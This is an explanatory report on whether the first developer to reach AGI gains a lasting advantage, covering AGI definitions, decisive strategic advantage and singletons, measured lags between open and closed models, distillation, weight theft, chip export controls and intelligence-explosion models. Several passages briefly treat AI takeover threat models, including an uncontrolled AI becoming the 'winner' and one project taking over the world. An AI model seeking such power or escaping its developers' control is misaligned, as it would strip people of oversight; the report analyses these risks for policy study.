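# Does the first actor to reach AGI win? The arguments, and the views of open-source accelerationists, utopians and large technology firms

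## What it means to be first and to win

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and many of the people who run, fund and advise them believe that whoever succeeds first will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. People act on this belief even though nobody can yet check the facts about technology, economics and war that determine whether it is true.

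A firm that expects the first to reach AGI to take nearly all the gains has a reason to spend far beyond its income. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), who runs OpenAI, concedes that the company looks "weird" for "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", though he attributes the spending to a belief in universal prosperity. Governments face the same temptation. Mateusz, who wrote about the AI race for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites a US congressional commission that urged Congress to fund a new Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Activists need to know how much the first arrival would win before they can choose between preventing a monopoly on AGI, which matters most if the winner takes everything, and opposing a race that sacrifices safety for very little if a lead lasts only a few months.

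### Where the finishing line is

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't require consciousness or human-like thought. This report uses the term slightly more loosely, to include systems that only match people. The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to AGI first. This would typically apply once the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The definition of AGI therefore affects when OpenAI should stop competing. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which makes that moment even harder to identify.

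*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by cognitive ability, as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard theory of human cognition to identify ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-5 scored 57 percent in 2025, with zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. The researchers call their target "human-level" rather than "economy-level" AI, and they do not offer the score as a forecast of automation. The GPT-5 score is out of date, but the distinction is still useful because an AI could replace millions of office workers and still fail the memory tests.

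François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, judges systems by how efficiently they learn skills on unfamiliar tasks. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under Chollet's approach and the psychometric one, and the economic definitions gave no verdict for lack of evidence about AI replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't settle whether newer models are AGI, but they do show how much the answer depends on the definition.

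Microsoft and OpenAI once needed a definition of AGI that a court could apply, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse when AGI was reached. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the wording changed. A 2023 agreement defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they abandoned the clause and made the payments between them independent of technical progress.

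### September 2026

The dispute became public on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that in the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He went further in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Huang had offered one in March, the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that he did not return to it in September.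 Nvidia also sold the chips that trained Astra, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether that gave Huang a financial reason to say AGI had arrived.

Astra's results were remarkable but uneven. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in an unfamiliar environment, where it must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. On AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam, which are closer to paid work, it scored 41.4 and 59.3 percent respectively. No benchmark covers the whole economy, but the last two scores make it hard to argue that Astra met the charter's definition.

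The objections vary in quality. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) he was confident that Astra could not do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. He is probably right, but an AI with such gaps might still do most paid work. The economist Basil Halperin complained to Roytburg that he had to supervise GPT-5.6 for three hours while it moved his playlists, which is weak evidence about Astra because it is a different model. His better argument is that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so expectations of rapid growth should push up real interest rates, by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, but they are still far below the roughly 10 percent that would go with the growth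 some AI executives predict.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, which were clumsy but general. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks today's systems still fall short because a truly intelligent one would learn far more from far less reading. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

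"First to AGI" is therefore a poor description of a race. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) cites the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will find the turning point, even afterwards. Outsiders may also not know about the most capable model. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said the proof came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra. The proof was still under independent scrutiny when AGI Society described it on 10 September. The rest of the argument depends on how far ahead the leader is when AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance between rivals, whether or not anyone calls it AGI at the time.

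### Four senses of winning

On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent, while shares of CoreWeave, a computing provider with close ties to OpenAI, rose 15 percent. One analyst said the reason was that Astra had given OpenAI the best model for the first time in about a year. Investors reacted as if a company had pulled ahead of its competitors in a market.

In its mildest sense, winning means leading a market. Nvidia leads the market for AI chips. It took in $96 billion in one quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year before, but it still has competitors and customers who might leave. Being ahead does not guarantee profits on that scale. Halperin thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could end up like the ride-hailing firms Uber and Lyft, which make money but far less than Google does.

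A country has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until rivals cannot catch up. Suppose two countries begin with economies of equal size, and AGI lets one grow by 10 percent a year while the other grows by 2 percent. The first economy is 2.1 times as large as the second after ten years, and 4.5 times as large after twenty. The advantage is decisive if the richer country can spend its surplus on chips, power stations and research that keep its growth above its rival's. If the rival adopts the same AI in year five and then grows just as fast, the first economy stays about 1.5 times as large, so its lead is large but not decisive.

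The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a superiority in technology and other resources sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". The nearest historical case is the early Cold War, when the United States could deliver atomic weapons and the Soviet Union could not. The blogger pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that some senior American officers wanted to strike while that lasted, but Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill. Such an advantage is harder to gain today because a nuclear power that survives a first strike can hit back. An attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons or leadership, or shield its own population from retaliation. Ordinary superiority is far from enough. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger by every measure but failed to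 impose the government it wanted.

A singleton, also Bostrom's term, is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, whether a state, a firm, an alliance or an AI. A world government that no country could leave would be one. An actor might hold a decisive strategic advantage but never form a singleton because it is unwilling to use that advantage. pimpale would count that unwillingness against the advantage itself, since a weapon its owner would never use does not determine the outcome. A singleton could also form without any single country winning, if the leading countries agreed by treaty to pool AI development in one international body and punish anyone who broke away.

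### From Good to Bostrom

The reasoning behind these stronger senses goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, so each machine could build a better one until human intelligence was far behind. The novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s as the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, warned from 2001 that the process might take days or even hours. He later coined the term "pivotal act" for using a well-controlled AI to stop every competing project.

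Good wrote about machines overtaking people, and Bostrom asked how the same process would affect the balance between one project and its rivals. He described the singleton in a 2005 essay and the decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Both concepts have since shaped the debate, even among people who do not use his terms. In 2024 two widely read essays, by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, brought the idea of a decisive advantage into American policy. Aschenbrenner wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority".

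Some early theorists imagined an AI made of explicit program code that could rewrite itself quickly, going from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks. Today's models need long and expensive training, so pimpale expects them to take months or years to make the same progress. That leaves time for several projects to advance together, which makes it less likely that any one of them will gain a decisive advantage.

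### The argument in six premises

Getting from "first to AGI" to "wins" takes up to six steps.

1. One actor arrives clearly ahead. If several projects reach similar abilities within weeks of each other, there is no first in any useful sense.
2. Rivals cannot soon copy, steal or rediscover what it has. Soviet spies supplied data that guided their country's atomic programme, and the American monopoly was short.
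3. The lead grows once AI does AI research. This is Good's feedback loop, with the addition that it must favour the leader over a follower who has a similar loop of its own.
4. The lead converts into economic or military dominance. A brilliant weapon design still needs factories, physical tests and an army that can use it.
5. Rivals neither pre-empt nor combine against the leader. A state that expects to lose everything has a motive to sabotage data centres, or worse, before the leader is ready.
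6. The actor controls its AI. Otherwise the AI may be the winner, or there may be none.

Someone can find each step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the six premises has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. The numbers are only an illustration, and the probabilities are conditional because groups of premises tend to be true or false together. For instance, a very fast intelligence explosion would make premise 3 true and would also leave rivals little time to copy the leader or attack it.

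The milder senses of winning need fewer of them, and need them in weaker forms.

| Sense of winning | 1. Clear lead | 2. No quick copying | 3. Lead grows | 4. Lead converts | 5. Rivals hold back | 6. Control of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading a market | A small one will do | Long enough to win customers | Not needed | Into sales | Not needed | Enough to sell the product |
| Decisive economic advantage | Needed | For years | Needed, unless reinvested profits have the same effect | Into faster growth | Needed | Needed |
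| Decisive strategic advantage | Needed | Until the leader can act | Needed, unless the starting lead is huge | Into military power | Needed | Needed |
| Singleton under the first actor | Needed | Indefinitely | Needed, unless the starting lead is huge | Into lasting rule over rivals | Needed | Needed |

Much confusion arises because people present evidence for the top row as evidence for the bottom row. Strong sales, for example, show that a firm leads a market, but they are not evidence for or against premises 3, 5 or 6.

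The premises also don't settle whether anyone should race. Mateusz distinguishes three claims: that the United States could gain a decisive advantage from AI, that it would be good if it did, and that racing is its best option once other countries react. A race can leave both sides worse off even if one of them finishes ahead. Someone can also consistently doubt that AI will give any country control of the world and still fear a catastrophe, since an AI might wreck a civilisation without being able to bring it intact under a particular government's control.

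### Three camps

Open-source accelerationists want AI developers to move fast and release their models openly, so that no single actor controls the technology. They hope this will make premise 2 of the argument false.

Utopians, used here as a neutral term, expect AGI to create enough abundance to transform human life for the better. If that abundance reaches everyone, it may matter little who reached AGI first.

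Large technology firms spend heavily to stay at the frontier. Market leadership alone can justify much of that spending, though some executives say far more is at stake.

In this debate, "open" can mean either open weights or open source. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it responds. If the weights are open, anyone can download them, run the model and modify it, but the developer may keep the training data and code secret. Open source also requires the code for training and running the model and detailed information about the data. The difference matters considerably for premise 2 because open weights give a rival today's model but not the knowledge to build the next one. A firm can also open some models and keep others closed. For example, an October 2025 agreement with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met certain capability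 criteria.

The camps overlap. Altman, for example, runs a firm that spends heavily to lead and promises "universal prosperity", but he also warns that a small handful of companies could end up controlling superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. His remedy is to give as many people as possible access to AI. The Decoder noted that he doesn't mention having many competing providers. That is a different safeguard from wide access, because a billion people can use a model that one company owns and can withdraw, without reducing that company's lead.

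## How far ahead the leader is, and how rivals catch up

Evaluators can already use today's models to test premise 1, that one actor arrives clearly ahead, and premise 2, that rivals cannot soon copy it. They mainly measure the lag, which is the time a follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. Most published figures compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, and the figures for 2025 and 2026 range from about two to ten months. The top firms are often only weeks apart.

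### How to measure a lag

Models are good at some things and bad at others, so evaluators combine many tests into a capability index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, much as one might for students and exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, then rescales them so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half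 the time.

A follower's lag in months is the time between a leading model first reaching a given score and the follower releasing a model that matches it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this measure to the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compiles from tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In June 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The lag does not measure how much the leading models improved in the meantime. By June, the best closed model scored 60.

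In the best-known estimate, published in October 2025, the research group Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely. GPT-4 kept its lead over open models for about 14 months, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model.

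In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The test was generous to open models, because Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the estimated lag was six months. The rise from three months in the earlier estimate to four is weak evidence that followers are falling behind, because the earlier estimate's interval contains both numbers and Epoch changed its method in between.

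### Why the estimates disagree

Several evaluators have tested the same two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so we can see where the differences come from. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured hacking skills with 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers mathematics, science, software and hacking.

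| Evaluation | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Lag of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | About 2 months | 2 months or less, for coding |
| yaroslavvb, from the Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | About 8 months | About 6 months |

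Developers choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any scores. Some of those tests are also private, so nobody could have trained a model on the questions. One private test, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, though both scored 96 percent on problems from a public mathematics competition.

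The same pattern appears across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, where open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Training on public questions, or on similar ones, probably explains much of the difference. Some of it may be measurement error, because testers who keep their questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. Such an error is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own cloud servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores as a check.

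Lags also seem to be longer on long tasks than on short ones. AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them, and a model may stall either because it lacks a hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. An inability to sustain a plan matters as much as a missing skill in determining who could do most of the economy's work first.

Nobody has established whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The newest measurement, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates to 16 October 2026, puts Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in the same field. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and then fell, but the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and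 has grown since. Most of the independent evidence fits a lag of 4 to 8 months for 2026, and the private tests support the upper half of that range.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these figures describe models that evaluators could use. Epoch warns that leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for reasons of safety, profit or competition, and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September came from such a model. Suppose the leader withholds each model for three months and the follower releases at once. A public lag of four months then means a real lag of seven. If the follower also waits three months, the real lag is four months again, so only the difference between the two waiting times matters. Followers that compete on price have good reason to release quickly, so the true gap is probably larger than the public one, though outsiders can't tell by how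 much.

### First place in autumn 2026

A leading company's closest rival is usually another closed developer, so the lag of open models is only part of the evidence on premise 1. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president spoke of an AGI era. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Astra second on its index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the two level on 53 points, with Astra costing about 40 percent as much per task. Between the two reports, Astra's measured gain over OpenAI's previous model rose from four points to six, which suggests that differences of a point or two mean little.

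Google was seventh among the developers on 4 September, behind the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. It had spent the summer releasing small, fast models but not its new flagship, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Its co-founder Sergey Brin had joined a team set up to improve its models' coding. On 28 October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could access, took first place on the index. Google had gone from seventh to first in 54 days, but it lost the lead in less than three weeks. By 17 November Anthropic was first again with Claude Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, came third a day later. OpenAI did not hold first place alone on any of these dates.

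The index changed over the year, so the ranks are more reliable than the scores. GLM-5.2's 51 points in June and Astra's 53 in September are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests and doubled the weight of private ones in between.

For released models, these changes are strong evidence against premise 1. A firm with the best model can expect a rival to pass it within weeks, so customers have little reason to commit to one supplier. Many customers don't need the best model anyway. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of AI systems. This ranking exaggerates their share of the whole market, since most people who use Anthropic's Claude don't go through OpenRouter, but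 it shows how readily developers switch suppliers when switching is easy.

The rankings are much weaker evidence about the stronger senses of winning. The United States kept its lead throughout the autumn even as the leading company changed, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American. An index also averages many skills, and an actor might gain a decisive advantage from only one of them, such as hacking or AI research. Whether a lead of a few weeks could be enough depends on how much AI improves in those weeks, especially once AI does the research.

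### How followers catch up

Followers learn from leaders in several ways, but many of these methods also help the leader. If a leader has ten times as much computing power as a follower, and both discover how to train models with half the computing power, the leader still has a ten-to-one advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) therefore examines which methods help followers more than leaders.

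Both the leader and its rivals can use published research. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But a company that releases its model openly also helps its richer competitors. Copying takes time even when the method is public. If a training run lasts three months, a follower that starts one on the day it learns a secret will finish three months behind, and in practice it also has to run experiments to find out which details matter.

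Staff who change employer spread ideas through the industry, though on balance this probably doesn't favour the followers. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, but the leaders also recruit from smaller rivals and universities, and they pay more. Epoch puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

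Independent discovery is easier once somebody has shown that something is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, without publishing how it had trained the model to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, a little over four months later. Epoch roughly estimates that R1 took a tenth as much computing power to train. Secrecy looked more effective a few years ago, when a speaker in ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI* said that research had moved behind closed doors, that no open model came close to GPT-4, and that the gap was widening. DeepSeek had an open model at that level about 14 months after GPT-4's release. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that a growing share of progress now comes from additional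 training and longer thinking time after a model's release. Followers can add these to their own models without starting from scratch.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and often the reasoning, and trains its own model to produce the same text. That model can learn in days what the stronger model's developer found through expensive trial and error. The developer copying it needs only access to the product, not the weights.

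Distilling a model takes a modest amount of data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

DeepSeek's own experiments show how much of R1's ability its students kept. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 71.5 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 and 62.1 percent. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 and 33.8 percent, and the GPQA score is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, since each question has four answer choices. Small students can also do poorly on other tasks, particularly recalling facts, even when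 they score well on these tests.

Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can save a follower several times the computing power, though probably not ten times. It is the most useful of the legal and semi-legal methods because it mainly helps the side that is behind. It also depends on the leader's cooperation, since rivals can't copy the leader's strongest model if the company keeps it for internal use or sells it only to selected customers. Even with a good teacher model, a follower that wants strong reasoning on a range of tasks probably still needs chips so that its own model can learn from its own attempts.

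### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a model's weights eliminates the lag, at least for a while. The weights of even a very large model fit on ordinary storage. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over six hours. One intruder or disloyal employee could therefore steal a model that can cost billions of dollars to develop.

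The thief would still need enough chips to run the model for many users, and would not automatically get the training data, the code or the team building the next version. Unless the thief breaks in again, it starts to fall behind as soon as the victim releases an improvement. A stolen model might still be enough for an actor that wants only one capability, such as hacking, or that can use the model to speed up its own research. Public measurements would probably miss such a theft, because a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret. For premise 2, this means a developer several months ahead of rivals who don't steal models may have no lead over a capable intelligence service.

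### A fast follower: Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. By the next day Axios had also published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In tests by Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and interfaces. In Arena's general ranking it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less. Earlier estimates had put China six to twelve months behind the United States.

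A week later the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, reported on its hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In the simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes ran only a few tests. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the advantage available to an ordinary customer would have been somewhat smaller.

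Both results can be right. Users can judge a web page at a glance, and a developer can easily collect good examples to train on. Writing a working attack takes a long chain of correct steps, and leading companies try to stop their public models from helping with it. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, with six as his best guess, and called it "somewhat distilled".

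Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, went further and accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the weak hacking results support the accusation. A distilled model would plausibly be weak at whatever the original model refuses to do. But a company short of chips might also produce a model that is weak at long tasks, because it couldn't train the model on them as much. The test scores therefore can't establish whether Moonshot distilled Anthropic's model.

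Moonshot released the weights soon afterwards, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported. The release gave every other developer a much stronger starting point. It cannot be undone, which is one reason governments argue about whether to restrict such releases. By early September Moonshot ranked fifth among developers on the Artificial Analysis index. It had never taken the lead, but it was close enough to threaten American firms' prices.

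### Computing power and chip controls

Computing power is the main thing a follower cannot copy. Developers use it to train models, serve customers and, above all, run experiments to decide what to train next. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI doubts that any combination of copying and clever engineering can make up for a tenfold difference at the frontier.

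Matching a level of capability that the leader has already reached takes much less computation than reaching it first. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months before. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for Kimi K2.5 and about eleven times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. A company can therefore follow closely for years without coming any nearer to overtaking, because each time it matches the leader's old model, the leader has already trained a better one.

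The United States has tried to keep China far behind. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models and of chipmaking equipment, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. Four years later the best Chinese models were still only months behind. Critics can take that as proof that the controls failed, and supporters can reply that the gap might have closed without them. Chinese companies have smuggled chips and rented them abroad, so the controls have never had their full effect. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but finds the longer term hard to predict because China may learn to make competitive chips of its own. Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening.

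Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a new American rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips in data centres abroad.

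Less frequent releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model came as close to the leader as before. Suppose a follower is four months behind when it releases a model, and the leader keeps improving steadily. If the follower releases a model every six months, its lag grows to ten months before each new release and averages seven. If it releases one every year, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. The effect on China as a whole should be smaller, because Z.ai, DeepSeek and others release models between Moonshot's releases. The effect also depends on how many licences the American government grants.

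## Whether a lead grows once AI does AI research

In 2026 the leading developer's closest rivals trail it by weeks, and most others by months. According to premise 3, such a lead grows once AI does AI research, so a gap that hardly matters today could become overwhelming. For that to happen, automated research has to speed up progress a great deal, and the speedup has to help the leader more than the followers, who will have AI researchers of their own.

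### The software feedback loop

A developer can improve its AI without buying more chips, by finding better training methods, better data or cheaper ways of running its models. If AI systems take over all of this work, each improvement lets the developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, or makes each of them more able, and this stronger workforce looks for the next improvement. But the easy improvements run out, so each new one takes more work to find. Progress accelerates only if the workforce's capacity grows faster than the work each improvement requires.

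Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, model the loop with a growth equation from economics:

dS/dt = c × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

S is how much AI work the software gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and dS/dt is how fast S grows. R is the research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. Dividing λ by β gives r, the number of times software output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research done so far lets the same chips do four times as much AI work.

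When AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to S, so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ − β). The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

If λ is 1 and r is 1.2, each doubling of the software needs 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce has become twice as productive, so the doubling takes only 89 percent as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research as the last and takes 35 percent longer even with the same gain in productivity, so progress continues but slows.

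### How large r might be

No developer has fully automated its research, so estimates of r come from fields where people did the work. Forethought starts from computer vision, where Epoch AI compared the growth in research effort with the fall in the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy. Each doubling of research input went with about 1.4 doublings of efficiency. Forethought raises this figure because better software makes models more capable as well as cheaper to train, then lowers it because the human researchers had growing computing power for experiments, which automated research on a fixed stock of chips would lack.

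In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden give a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their simulations give about a 60 percent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. The range includes values well below 1, so the data don't rule out a loop that fades. The estimate also extrapolates from human researchers in one field to AI researchers in another, and the adjustments are partly judgement.

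### What a constant lag is worth

A leader's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level four months later. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is 2^(4/6), or about 1.6, times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the same four months make the leader 2^4, or 16, times as capable.

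Whether this happens depends on the value of r. The table applies Forethought's equation to two developers, one four months behind the other, with equal numbers of chips and fully automated research. It assumes that λ is 1, that the first doubling takes six months and that neither developer learns anything from the other. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Leader's advantage after ten doublings |
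|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 percent longer | About 27 years | 1.03 times |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | 1.6 times |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | About 3 years | 3.5 times |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | About 20 months | About 50 times |

At Forethought's central estimate, a four-month lead is worth roughly twice as much after three years. That is a large commercial advantage, but a follower with four times as many chips could still do more AI work in total. At r = 2, the same lead would be very hard to offset with hardware. These figures don't account for any limit on how good software can get. Such a limit would let the follower close the gap in power once the leader reached it.

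The lag itself stays at four months in every row because the follower makes the same progress as the leader, only later. The lag would shorten if the follower could copy the leader's work. It would lengthen if the leader had more chips for its AI researchers, or if it used a strong model internally and sold only a weaker one.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single project could gain such an advantage through gradual progress, although many people had concluded that this would take a sudden jump in capability. He accepted the forecast of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still put the chance that one project would become able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

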